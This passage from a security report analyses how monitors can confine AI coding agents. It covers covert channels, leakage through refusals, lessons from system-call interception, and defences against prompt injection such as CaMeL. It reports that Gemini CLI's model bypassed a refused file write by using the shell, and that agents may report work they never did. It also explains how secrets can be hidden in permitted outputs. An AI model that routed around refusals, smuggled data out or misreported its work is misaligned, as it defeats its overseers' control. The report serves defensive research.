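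One way around the limit is to analyse the program before it runs. The seL4 group's proof about information flow covers every execution that its assumptions allow, so no monitor has to detect leaks at run time. But this requires a program that people can analyse. In *Causality Laundering*, a paper about monitors for agents, Chinaei (2026) considers it impractical to track every indirect flow of information through a language model, because the model's internal reasoning is opaque.

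### Labels as an approximation

In practice, monitors protect secrets by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property. The most common method is to label each piece of data, for example as public or secret. Anything a program computes from several pieces of data gets the most restrictive of their labels, and the monitor blocks anything labelled secret from being sent to a public destination. A monitor can enforce this policy because each decision depends only on what has already happened in the current execution.

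The monitor also refuses some harmless actions. The two-state automaton in effect labels the whole program, so once the program has read a secret file, the monitor blocks even a message that says "lunch at noon". Finer labels on individual pieces of data would let that message through but would still block the result of multiplying a secret number by zero, even though it is always zero. Millen (1987) reported that analysis techniques based on information-flow models had found covert channels but often overestimated the actual flows and flagged compromises that didn't exist.

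Finer labels can also miss real leaks. Suppose a program sends the word "hello" if a secret bit is 1 and sends nothing if it is 0. The word isn't secret, and the program didn't compute it from anything secret, but whether it arrives reveals the bit. When the bit is 0, the monitor has no message to inspect. To catch this leak, the monitor has to label everything the program does as a result of testing the bit, including what it doesn't send. If the monitor can't tell which later actions depend on the test, it has to treat every later action as secret, as the two-state automaton does. Designers of monitors for agents face the same choice, and a later chapter describes how some of them use labels.

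### Monitors that hold, drop or add actions

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can also suppress an action, insert one of their own, or do both. They call the kind that does both an edit automaton, because it edits the stream of actions between the program and the outside world. They expect a good monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever reaches the outside world obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a program that already obeys the policy has the same effects as it would without the monitor.

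One of their examples is a market where anyone who takes some apples has to pay for the same number, before or after taking them. Suppose a program tries to take three apples before paying. If a monitor can only allow the step or halt the program, allowing it may let the program leave without paying, and halting it may stop an honest customer who was about to pay. An edit automaton holds the action back and lets the program continue. If the program then pays for three apples, the monitor releases both actions together. If it does something else, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

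Insertion helps when repeating an action does no harm. In another of their examples, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts the action of showing one to the driver. The passenger might have shown it later anyway, but showing it twice is acceptable.

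For programs that always finish, an edit automaton can enforce any property, meaning any policy that a computer can check on each execution separately. It holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far is legal and then releases them, so only legal sequences reach the outside world.

Programs that run forever make this harder, because the monitor might wait forever too. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), proved that the method works for infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an endless execution is legal exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the execution so far is legal. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. The monitor can enforce this requirement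 by withholding all the program's other effects until the record appears, so it doesn't have to make the program write one.

The method fails for the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program that runs forever could always open a new file before closing the previous one. It would obey the rule, since it would eventually close each file. But after the first step at least one file would always be open, so the monitor would never release anything.

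Holding an action back also assumes that its effect on the outside world can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot withhold an email until it sees how the program uses the reply, because no reply comes until the email is sent. Some programs need the result of each action before they can choose the next. *Edit Automata* shows that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if it must release each legal action before it considers the next one and the program could attempt any sequence of actions.

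This restriction matters for agents because a model usually reads the result of one tool call before it makes another. A harness can hold back changes to a file by applying them to a temporary copy, which the model can then read as if the changes were real. It can't do the same for an email to a stranger, because it has no copy of the stranger's inbox. Some agent designs hold effects back where they can. But even a monitor that can hold back and insert actions can't enforce noninterference exactly, because an edit automaton still observes only one execution.

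### Lampson's confinement problem

Secrets can also escape by routes that a policy doesn't mention. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. A modern example would be a tax calculator that needs the customer's income. The access controls work, so the program can read only what the customer gives it.

The program can still harm the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, although the wrong answers would at least give the customer evidence for a complaint. Or it may pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would probably never know. Lampson called preventing this second harm the confinement problem. Confinement in his sense is a very strong guarantee, because the program must have no way to pass information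 to anyone but its caller. In the chapters that follow, "confinement" means the weaker guarantee that a program's effects leave its enclosure only through the monitor.

Lampson listed ways the data could leak. The program could store it until its owner next called, write it to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. A monitor can block these with ordinary access rules. Others are harder to block. The owner needs a copy of the bill, and the program could encode information in the amount. On some systems nobody can write to a file while another program is reading it, so a program that can only read a file can still signal to somebody who checks whether the file is busy. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and other programs running at the same time may be able to detect the change in speed. Lampson argued that a suitable code could get information through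 however small this effect was, as long as it wasn't zero.

He sorted these routes into three groups: storage that the operating system maintains, legitimate outputs such as the bill, and "covert channels", which nobody intended for communication. The Orange Book later counted misuse of shared storage as a covert channel too. In this report, the term also includes messages hidden in a choice among permitted outputs.

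A program would certainly be confined if it could not store anything between calls or call any other program, including the operating system, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program could call the operating system and other programs, provided each was either confined itself or trusted by the customer not to leak. For the bill and the covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the customer determines what goes into each channel. The customer would work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would slow the program down or generate false activity so that its visible effect on the machine matched what the customer had specified. Lampson knew that this could be inefficient, so for customers who could accept some leakage he suggested just limiting how much information the covert channels could carry.

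### How fast is too fast?

The Multics developer Tom Van Vleck (1990) recalls on the website Multicians that, around 1976, he told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen came back with two programs running on a busy Multics system at MIT. When somebody typed a phrase into one, the other printed it a few seconds later, with an occasional wrong letter. The programs used only permitted operations and communicated only through their effect on which pages of a public file were in main memory.

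Van Vleck concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". Noise reduces the amount of information a channel can carry, which Digital's fuzzy clocks relied on, but usually not to zero. Mullen slightly overstated this when he told Van Vleck that noise made no difference to the rate. Closing a channel completely tends to mean giving up the benefits of sharing. For example, to stop programs from signalling through their demand for the processor, the scheduler would have to reserve time for each classification level and leave the processor idle when a level didn't use its share.

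The Orange Book accepted that some leakage would remain and set rough limits on its rate. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed a channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. The TCB was also supposed to be able, wherever possible, to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

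How much these rates matter depends on the size of the secret. The table compares a 2,000-character page, stored at 8 bits per character, with a 256-bit encryption key.

| Rate of the channel | Time to leak the page | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | under 3 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | about 4½ hours | just over 4 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | about 44 hours | about 43 minutes |

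At one bit per second, stealing a filing cabinet of documents would take far too long, but an encryption key could leak in minutes. Whoever has the key may then be able to read many documents.

### How much a permitted choice can carry

A program can leak information without using timing if it can choose among permitted actions. Someone who sees which of $N$ options the program chose, and knows what each option stands for, can learn up to $\log_2 N$ bits from the choice. Suppose the policy lets a program create a public file under any of 1,024 names. Each choice of name can carry 10 bits, so 26 files are enough to leak a 256-bit key. The monitor correctly allows all 26 because each name is permitted.

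Free text can carry far more information. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A reply of 500 tokens can therefore carry at most about 8,300 bits, enough for 32 such keys. A reply that has to look normal would carry much less, since nearly all sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish. But even if only two equally natural tokens were available at each point, the reply could carry 500 bits, or nearly two keys.

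These figures show how much the channel could carry, whether or not a given program would use it. They help in comparing designs because a designer can lower the bound without knowing what the program will try to do. If the monitor picks the file names, an example of what Lampson calls masking, the choice of name carries no information from the program. If a reply can only be "yes" or "no", it carries at most one bit. Each restriction also makes the program less useful, and a program that writes prose for other people has to keep most of its choices.

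### What a refusal reveals

Practical monitors often refuse a step and let the program continue. Schneider points out that a monitor that can either refuse a step or halt the program can enforce the same policies as one that can only halt it. But refusals give the program something new to observe. Each decision to allow or refuse can reveal up to one bit of information, and less if the program could have predicted it. A program that can keep making requests can collect many bits.

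In Chinaei's example, an agent influenced by a prompt injection tries to read a protected file. The monitor returns "permission denied", which reveals that the file exists, since a missing file would have returned "file not found". The agent can then mention this in an email that the policy permits. The refused call returned no secret data, so a monitor that only tracks labels on returned data doesn't flag the email. The paper proposes a monitor that records refusals and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by them, but it doesn't claim full noninterference.

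Database researchers had met the same problem in systems that answer questions about a group of people while protecting each individual. Suppose a database has already revealed that three people's salaries add up to £150,000, and someone then asks for the highest salary. If the answer is £50,000, all three must earn exactly that, so the database refuses. If the answer is higher, nobody can work out what a particular person earns, so the database replies. The asker can follow the same reasoning, so a refusal reveals all three salaries.

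Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed solving this by having the database decide whether to refuse without looking at the salaries. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the asker already knows. The asker could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing about the salaries. A file system can do something similar by giving the same reply for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist. As with labels, the system then refuses more often. In the salary example, the database has to refuse to reveal the highest salary whatever the three people earn, even though a reply would usually have been harmless.

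## Where does the monitor stand around a language model, and does every effect pass it?

A monitor for an agent has to stand outside the model, between the text the model writes and the first thing that text changes. In three widely used coding agents that researchers tested in 2026, some effects bypassed the checks. For example, one agent's file tool refused a write, and the model then made the same write through a different tool. Even a check on everything the software does would miss what people do after reading the model's answer.

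### The old terms applied to an agent

Suppose Baker, from the airlift office in the first chapter, asks an agent to tidy up the shipments file. In the Anderson panel's vocabulary, the agent is the subject, the file is the object and the write is the access. The model requests the write with a tool call, but the file doesn't change until the harness carries out the call with Baker's permissions, so a check in the harness can still stop the write.

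One tool call can involve many accesses, though. Coding agents usually have a shell tool, which passes a line of text to the computer's command interpreter. That line can start a program that opens hundreds of files and contacts other machines. A check on tool calls can examine only that line, while the operating system handles each access separately.

Engineers can put a check in any of five places:

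| Position | What the check can use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: rules in the text the model reads | Everything else the model reads | The model may ignore the rules |
| Training: habits built into the model | The same | The habits may fail on unfamiliar text |
| Tool call: code in the harness | The name and details of the requested operation | What a program does once the call has started it |
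| Process: the operating system's checks on running programs | Each file, network address and new program | Why the program wants it, and whose text prompted the request |
| Machine: the edge of a container or virtual machine | Traffic in and out | Everything that happens inside |

A rule in the prompt or a trained habit is not a monitor in the panel's sense, because the subject would be checking itself.

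### One subject, many authors

The panel's scheme depends on identifying the user for whom a program is running. Even if Baker had borrowed his program from a dishonest colleague, the system could still identify him as its user, and one row of the access table limited what the program could do.

By the 1990s, a stranger's document could act with the permissions of the person who opened it. Lecture notes for MIT's *System call interposition* (2025) give the example of a web browser that displayed PostScript files using Ghostscript, a program that allowed those files to read and write other files and to start programs. A document viewer needs very few permissions, so it was a good candidate for tight restrictions.

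An agent has the same problem but needs far more permissions to be useful. The model receives its developer's standing instructions, its user's request, web pages, files and earlier tool results all as text. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, but the harness can trace a tool call only as far back as the model. It can also identify who started the session, but not whose words led the model to make the call.

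If the row for Baker's agent allows it to send email, anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to use that permission. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it holds authority on one person's behalf and an outsider tricks it into using it. Some newer designs, such as CaMeL in the next chapter, try to track where text came from.

### An inventory of missing protections

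*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as an operating system, since it starts programs, manages files, loads extensions and saves its state, and examines which of an operating system's protections it has. Processors have numbered privilege levels called rings, and the operating system's kernel normally runs in ring 0, the most powerful. The title means that everything the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, with no lower level for actions prompted by a stranger's text. The comparison to ring 0 is a little loose, since an ordinary user has less power than a kernel.

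They took their checklist of 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard operating-system textbooks because a list drawn from research on agents would leave out protections that nobody in that field had thought about. They looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in product documentation, source code and the research literature, and gave each mechanism a verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning | Number | Example |
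|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works in essentially the same way | 11 | Hooks, which let the user's own code intercept a tool call |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | Keeping file access inside one folder |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 | An audit log that the agent can rewrite |

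Nine of the 116 also carry a fifth label, "novel", for problems that operating systems never had. One is that tokens are a computing resource billed by use, so a runaway task directly costs money. Only four of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms are protections: hooks, separate memory for each process, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four act at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on.

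The 65 missing mechanisms are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. The computer's operating system also supplies some of what the agent lacks. For example, an administrator can set a memory limit for the agent as a whole. But the operating system cannot give Baker's request more permissions than a web page when both act through the same model.

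The amount of evidence behind the verdicts also varies. The researchers tested 25 mechanisms and relied on published work for ten, three of which they also tested. The other 84 verdicts come from their own analysis of documentation and design. "Missing" means that they found no counterpart, which they acknowledge doesn't prove none exists.

### Which defences meet the three requirements?

Li and colleagues also graded 11 kinds of defence against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the prompt, such as an instruction to stay inside one folder, failed all three:

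1. The model may not follow the rule, so the check isn't always in force.
2. The rule shares the model's input with the text it should control, and an injected instruction can override it.
3. The rule's effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect in advance.

Placing markers around untrusted text failed for the same reasons. Training a model to put its developer's instructions above instructions in documents did slightly better, because it partly met the requirement of being hard to bypass, but it failed the other two. A defence that fails all three can still be worth having if it makes prompt injection succeed less often, but nobody can count on it to stop a particular attack.

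All seven defences outside the model got full marks for being impossible to bypass and for being tamper-proof. Three of them, including the sandbox on the host computer, also got full marks for being verifiable. The other four, including hooks, got partial marks for that.

These marks are generous in two ways. Li and colleagues use "verifiable" to mean that somebody can check the policy in advance, whereas Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to analyse completely. A sandbox that relies on an ordinary kernel with millions of lines of code can therefore meet their standard but not his. The marks also describe how each kind of defence works in principle, and the researchers' own experiments found gaps in installed products.

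*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an execution boundary as the last point at which a system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect. The paper treats whether every route to an effect crosses that point as a property of each deployment. Its specification covers what happens at the boundary and explicitly doesn't establish complete mediation. An opinion piece in The Next Web, *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, is less careful about the difference between a design and an installation. It recommends a small policy engine outside the model and says the engine is always invoked because "nothing reaches a real resource without passing through it", which assumes that somebody has installed it correctly.

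### Tests on three coding agents

Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, programs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that let a model work on a developer's computer. Each run used a fresh container, an isolated part of a machine, with no internet access. All three programs used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model chose. In other runs, the real model chose the calls, usually in five runs for each combination of agent and setting. The researchers judged the outcome by inspecting the container, because a tool's report could be wrong. In one case, a tool printed "deleted" after the agent had refused the command.

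They tested each agent in its default permission mode, a mode for editing files, and a "bypass" mode. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes outside the project folder, while the other two agents' file tools allowed them. But a shell command could write to the same place in all three agents. With the real model in control, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after its file tool had blocked the write.

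The Gemini CLI result shows that a refusal by one tool is a weak control when another tool can do the same job. The bypass-mode result doesn't show that every agent is open by default, because people choose that mode to skip checks. In the other two modes, Claude Code asked the user for approval and Codex CLI relied on a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforced, and both checks held.

Network access followed the same pattern. The web-page tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they would contact, but a scripted shell command could reach an internal machine under all three agents. The table gives counts from this and other tests. The first and last rows come from runs with the real model.

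| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached an internal machine | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Resumed session loaded a forged user message | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Sub-agent could write outside the folder exactly when its parent could | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Model printed a secret belonging to another process | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

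Claude Code has a zero in the first row because the model never tried, not because its harness blocked anything. All three products used the same model, so the researchers suspect that the different instructions and tools changed its behaviour, but they didn't separate the causes. In the last row, Gemini CLI's model also read the secret, but masked it before printing.

The second row concerns saved sessions, the transcripts that a coding agent keeps of its work and can reload later. When the researchers added a false record in the transcript's own format, all three agents passed it to the model as a message from the user. The agents ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked a record's format but not its source. An attacker with write access to the user's files therefore doesn't need prompt injection, because he can edit a saved session. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI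 could also rewrite their own transcripts.

Agents also keep notes between sessions. A note from one session became part of the model's instructions in the next, and a note in the user's personal settings loaded in every project. Deleting the note left a copy in the transcript. If a stranger's text causes the model to write such a note, the note may affect unrelated work days later.

In bypass mode, all three agents could change their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do this in its editing mode. The experiment didn't test whether the agents would then apply the changed settings.

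The third row of the table concerns sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job. They inherited all of their parent's permissions, even if their part of the job needed far fewer. A sub-agent's report to its parent carries a label naming its sender. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could write a false label that looked exactly like a real one, while the other two systems altered the report so that a false label stood out. The researchers didn't test whether a false label changed what the parent model did.

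Stopping a task was unreliable too. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the program kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.

Two of the products can use a second model as a monitor, which approves or refuses the agent's actions. When the researchers made this monitor fail, for example by sending an empty reply or dropping the connection, both products retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action in every case. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. But the monitor has to read the text of the action, which the agent wrote, and Codex CLI's monitor also reads the agent's justification. Nobody tried to trick the monitors in these tests, so the results don't show how they would cope with an attack.

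Sometimes the model's good behaviour hid a missing check. Most of the agents' tools would overwrite a file that somebody else had changed since the agent last read it. In all 99 valid runs with the real model, that change survived because the model read the file again or only added to the end. A false date in a note also had no effect in 30 runs, because the model looked up the date. But when a tool returned a false time, the model accepted it in all 15 runs.

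Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 matched the researchers' analysis, seven needed a more precise description, and two changed from missing to degraded. The tests covered specific versions of three products, one model, and only runs without a person at the keyboard. Five identical results out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent. The experiments checked whether a boundary existed, and the paper reports no attack success rates.

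### What people learned from intercepting system calls

The gap between the file tool and the shell has a close precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, several groups tried to confine ordinary programs by monitoring their system calls and intercepting them. System calls seemed ideal for this because nearly everything a program does to files or the network goes through them. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes what went wrong with Janus, one such tool that he helped build.

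When a program running under Janus tried to open a file, a small addition to the kernel paused the program and passed the details to a separate program that held the policy. If the policy allowed the call, the kernel continued with it. Otherwise, the kernel returned an error.

One mistake in Janus came from keeping a second copy of the operating system's records. Suppose a policy allows a web server to use port 80 for TCP connections but not for UDP, another network protocol. Janus recorded each connection's type under the number the operating system assigned when the program created it. A program could create a UDP connection as number 6 and a TCP connection as number 7, close number 7, and copy number 6 into its place. Number 7 was now a UDP connection, but Janus still listed it as TCP and let it use the port. Experienced programmers wrote this code and other people reviewed it, but nobody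 noticed the error for several years.

Janus also had to deal with indirect ways around its restrictions. A program forbidden to open files can still create one by crashing, because the system may save a copy of its memory to disk. One program can pass an open file to another. A system service may fetch information that the program couldn't get itself, and a coding agent's shell tool can act for the model in a similar way.

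Janus could also fail if a path came to point to a different file between its check and the kernel's opening of the file. Suppose a program may use only files under /tmp and is working in the folder /tmp/foo/bar. It asks for the file ../../etc/shadow, where each pair of dots means "go up one folder". Janus works out that this means /tmp/etc/shadow and approves the request. Before the kernel opens the file, a second program moves the working folder up one level, to /tmp/bar. The same path now leads to /etc/shadow, so the kernel opens the system's password data, which Janus never approved.

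Moving the check into the kernel's own code can close such gaps, but outside tools remained vulnerable to them. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) demonstrated attacks of this general kind on three other systems. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) examined the pitfalls of system-call interception again.

Li and colleagues argue that hooks on tool calls have the same weakness, because a hook also inspects a request before something else carries it out. They didn't demonstrate such an attack on a hook. Wu and colleagues raise the related problem that an action's details can change after somebody has approved it. They want each permission to apply only to the exact final action and to be checked again when the system uses it.

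Blocking particular requests was also harder than it looked. Garfinkel describes three attempts to stop attacks that used symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. His team considered banning the creation of dangerous links, then banning the creation or renaming of any link, and then refusing to open files through links. Each had a workaround, such as renaming the folder that contained the link. Rules on shell commands have the same problem. Forbidding the standard command for deleting files doesn't stop a model from deleting them with one line of Python.

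Refusals could do harm. Some programs start with full privileges and then ask the system to remove them. If Janus refused that request and the program didn't check the result, the program kept running with full privileges. A language model is more likely to notice a refusal, but it may look for another way to finish the job, as Gemini CLI's model did. When Claude Code's monitor wrongly refused a harmless action, its message told the agent that it might try a different tool.

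### The search for missing checks in Linux

Garfinkel ended by questioning whether the system call was the right place for the check. He pointed to Linux Security Modules, a framework that puts the checks deeper inside the kernel. Its developers placed hooks just before sensitive operations, usually after the kernel has identified the file or connection a request refers to. At each hook, the kernel calls a security module, which allows or denies the operation.

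According to *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002), the framework's authorization hooks are faster and more secure than intercepting system calls. But verifying that they cover everything is harder, because developers placed them by hand throughout a large body of code instead of at one well-defined point.

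The same three researchers then searched that code for gaps. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, distinguish complete mediation, which they define as some check before every sensitive operation, from complete authorisation, which requires all the right checks. Deleting a file, for instance, needs permission to search the folder, change it and remove the file. Making only one of these checks would satisfy their definition of mediation but not of authorisation.

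The method labels each sensitive object in the source code as "unchecked" and changes the label to "checked" after a hook. An automatic tool then looks for any path by which an unchecked object reaches a function that needs a checked one. On four parts of Linux 2.4.9, it produced 524 warnings. Most were false alarms, many about functions that only counted or initialised things. Excluding those functions cut the total to 126.

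One warning led to a working attack. A program refers to an open file by a number, and the kernel's file-locking code looked up this number twice. The hook checked the file found by the first lookup, but the kernel locked the file found by the second. Between the lookups, another part of the program could make the number refer to a different file, so an attacker could lock a file that the hook had never approved. This could have mattered in practice because the login program tries to lock a file that every user can read. The developers fixed the fault.

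The tool also found that a program could keep reading a file through memory after its permissions had changed. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about this risk of relying on remembered checks. The developers decided that checking every read was optional and documented the exception. The search could not prove that the remaining code was safe, because it ignored some variables and was known to miss errors in a particular way.

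A complete set of hooks may not stay complete. In *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002) warn that later changes to the kernel may accidentally open holes. Coding agents also change quickly, and each new tool or extension may open another route around a check. A harness is ordinary code, so a similar search could look for tools that act without a check. That search would reveal little about the shell tool, because one approved call can start any program on the machine.

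### Moving the check to the edge of the machine

One answer is to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine and check what crosses its edge. The shell, the file tools and any program they start are then under the same restrictions. If the enclosure has no route to an internal machine, no tool inside it can reach that machine. The test containers that Li and colleagues used, for example, had no route to the internet. A relay connected each agent to the model and kept the password for the model service outside the container.

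Checking only tool calls can't ensure that every effect passes the monitor. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that a hook may inspect the details of a call but have no control over a program the tool starts.

But a check at the edge of the machine has less information about what an action means. An injected instruction in a web search result is well-formed data and breaks no rule about files or networks. If the model writes a false claim from that result into a report, the operating system treats this as an ordinary write to a permitted file. Zou and colleagues compare such a check to a network filter that examines addresses and misses an attack hidden in a database query.

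A hook on an email tool, for example, can inspect the recipient, subject and message. A check at the network's edge may have access only to an encrypted connection to a mail service, which looks the same whether the message goes to Baker's manager or to a thief. Digital's VAX kernel had a similar limit, since it could keep virtual machines apart but could not distinguish between people using the same one.

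Some tools also run on other companies' computers. The edge of Baker's machine can block a connection to such a service, but once it allows one, the service's own permissions determine what happens there.

Engineers can combine the two positions. The enclosure confines the agent by blocking every network route except one to an email tool, which runs outside and holds the password for the mail account. A check in that tool authorises or refuses each message. The agent can use the shell freely inside the enclosure, but its mail must pass the check. Zou and colleagues propose a system that follows this general pattern, with checks on the meaning of an action layered above operating-system checks. The arrangement works only if the enclosure has no other way out and the check on messages has a good policy.

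### Text that a person reads

An agent's answer to its user normally passes no such check, since producing it is the agent's purpose. But some of the answer's effects are automatic and can be controlled. For example, a reply may include a link to an image on an outside server, with private data hidden in the address. If the program that displays the reply fetches the image by itself, the data leaves without any tool call. Engineers can close this route by treating the display program as part of the enclosure and blocking such images.

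A person's own actions are much harder to cover. Suppose the policy lets Baker's agent read the shipments file but not change it. The agent tells him that three entries are duplicates, and he deletes them. The monitor allows this because Baker has permission to write to the file. If the entries weren't duplicates, the agent has caused a change that the policy bars it from making directly. The model may have made a mistake, or a supplier may have planted the claim in a message the agent read.

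Code can take a similar route. An agent changes a file in its own folder, which the policy allows. A developer accepts the change, and the code later runs on other machines with permissions the agent never had. The monitor checked the original write, but the code's later effects depend on its contents and on how carefully the developer read them.

An agent may also report work that it hasn't done. Li and colleagues describe such an operation as "claimed but not performed" and note that no operating-system mechanism has to deal with this. A tool-call log that the agent cannot change would help in simple cases. If the agent says that all the tests passed but the log shows no tests, somebody can catch the false claim. The log helps less if, for example, the agent read a contract but described it wrongly.

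Wu and colleagues distinguish systems that produce information from systems that produce actions. People can mostly judge information by whether its content is good, but with actions they also have to decide when one may take effect. Baker's case falls between the two, because the agent produced information and Baker acted on it. A designer could reduce the agent's influence by limiting its reply to a list of row numbers, which Baker would look up in the file. That would work for finding duplicates, but not for a user who wants an explanation or advice.

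## How do existing designs decide what a model may do, and at what cost?

Some designs apply fixed rules about where data came from and where it may go, while others let a person or a second model judge doubtful cases. Fixed rules stop nearly all planted instructions, but they also block much of the work that users want. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs using GPT-4.1. Without a defence, 47.0 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 82.7 per cent of harmless tasks. CaMeL, which relies on fixed rules, cut these figures to 0.2 and 38.0 per cent. The paper's own design, Kairos, asks a second model about doubtful actions. With it, 2.7 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.1 per cent of harmless tasks, but nobody can guarantee that the second model will decide correctly.

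### A request that depends on an untrusted file

Suppose Baker tells his agent, "Send Bob the document he asked for. The details are in Monday's meeting notes." The notes contain Bob's email address and his request for the fuel budget. Several people outside the office can edit the notes, and one has added an instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address.

The agent has to read the notes to do its job. After that, its next tool call might result from Baker's request or from the stranger's.

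The simplest defence takes away the email tool as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. This is the two-state monitor from the third chapter, with untrusted text in place of secret files. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, calls such a rule a fence and used a proof assistant to show that it stops planted text from revealing any secret that an agent that ignored the text would have kept. The proof holds however the model interprets the text, provided that each planted instruction causes a single tool call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the agent never gets the tool back.

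The fence keeps the payroll file in the office, but it also keeps the fuel budget there. Dongol points out that his security test doesn't detect this loss, so somebody has to check separately whether the agent can still complete its tasks. CaMeL, FIDES and Kairos are attempts to let the agent read the notes and still write to Bob.

### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the file

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023, which is to split the agent between two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the parts fit together:

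1. A planning model reads Baker's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
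4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The paper calls these tags capabilities. Unlike seL4's capabilities, they are records attached to data, and holding one doesn't give a program permission to do anything.

For Baker's request, the planning model might write this:

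```
notes    = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
document = read_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program sends one email, and nothing in the notes can add another. The quarantined model may well follow the planted instruction, but it can only return a wrong value. For example, it might return the outsider's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the outsider the fuel budget. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the tags and the policy.

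If the policy accepts only addresses from Baker's request or his contacts list, it stops the email to the outsider. It also stops the email when the notes contain Bob's real address, because both addresses come from the same file and carry the same tag. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar result from a formal model of CaMeL. In its example, a planted instruction could not change the subject or body of a message, but a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email stayed marked as untrusted, even though it was correct.

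The planning model could have avoided the refusal by looking Bob up in the contacts list. But it has to choose that lookup before the program runs, and CaMeL doesn't give it the policy.

Planted text can also change which document the program picks. If the quarantined model returns "payroll", the program fetches the payroll file and tries to send it to Bob. A policy can block this because the file's tag doesn't list Bob as a reader. But if the model returns last year's fuel budget, which Bob may read, no rule about sources and readers will catch the mistake.

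Because the program is written before any of it runs, other software can analyse it first. Nikolaou and colleagues turn each program into a finite-state model and check it against rules that cover the whole run. One rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. A monitor can't enforce a rule like this by halting the agent, but their checker can reject a program that might break it and show the planning model how the violation could occur. The checker assumes that a loop might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

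Writing the program first also limits what the agent can do. The program can use untrusted data to choose between branches, but it can't include steps that the planning model couldn't foresee. This makes a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" very hard to carry out.

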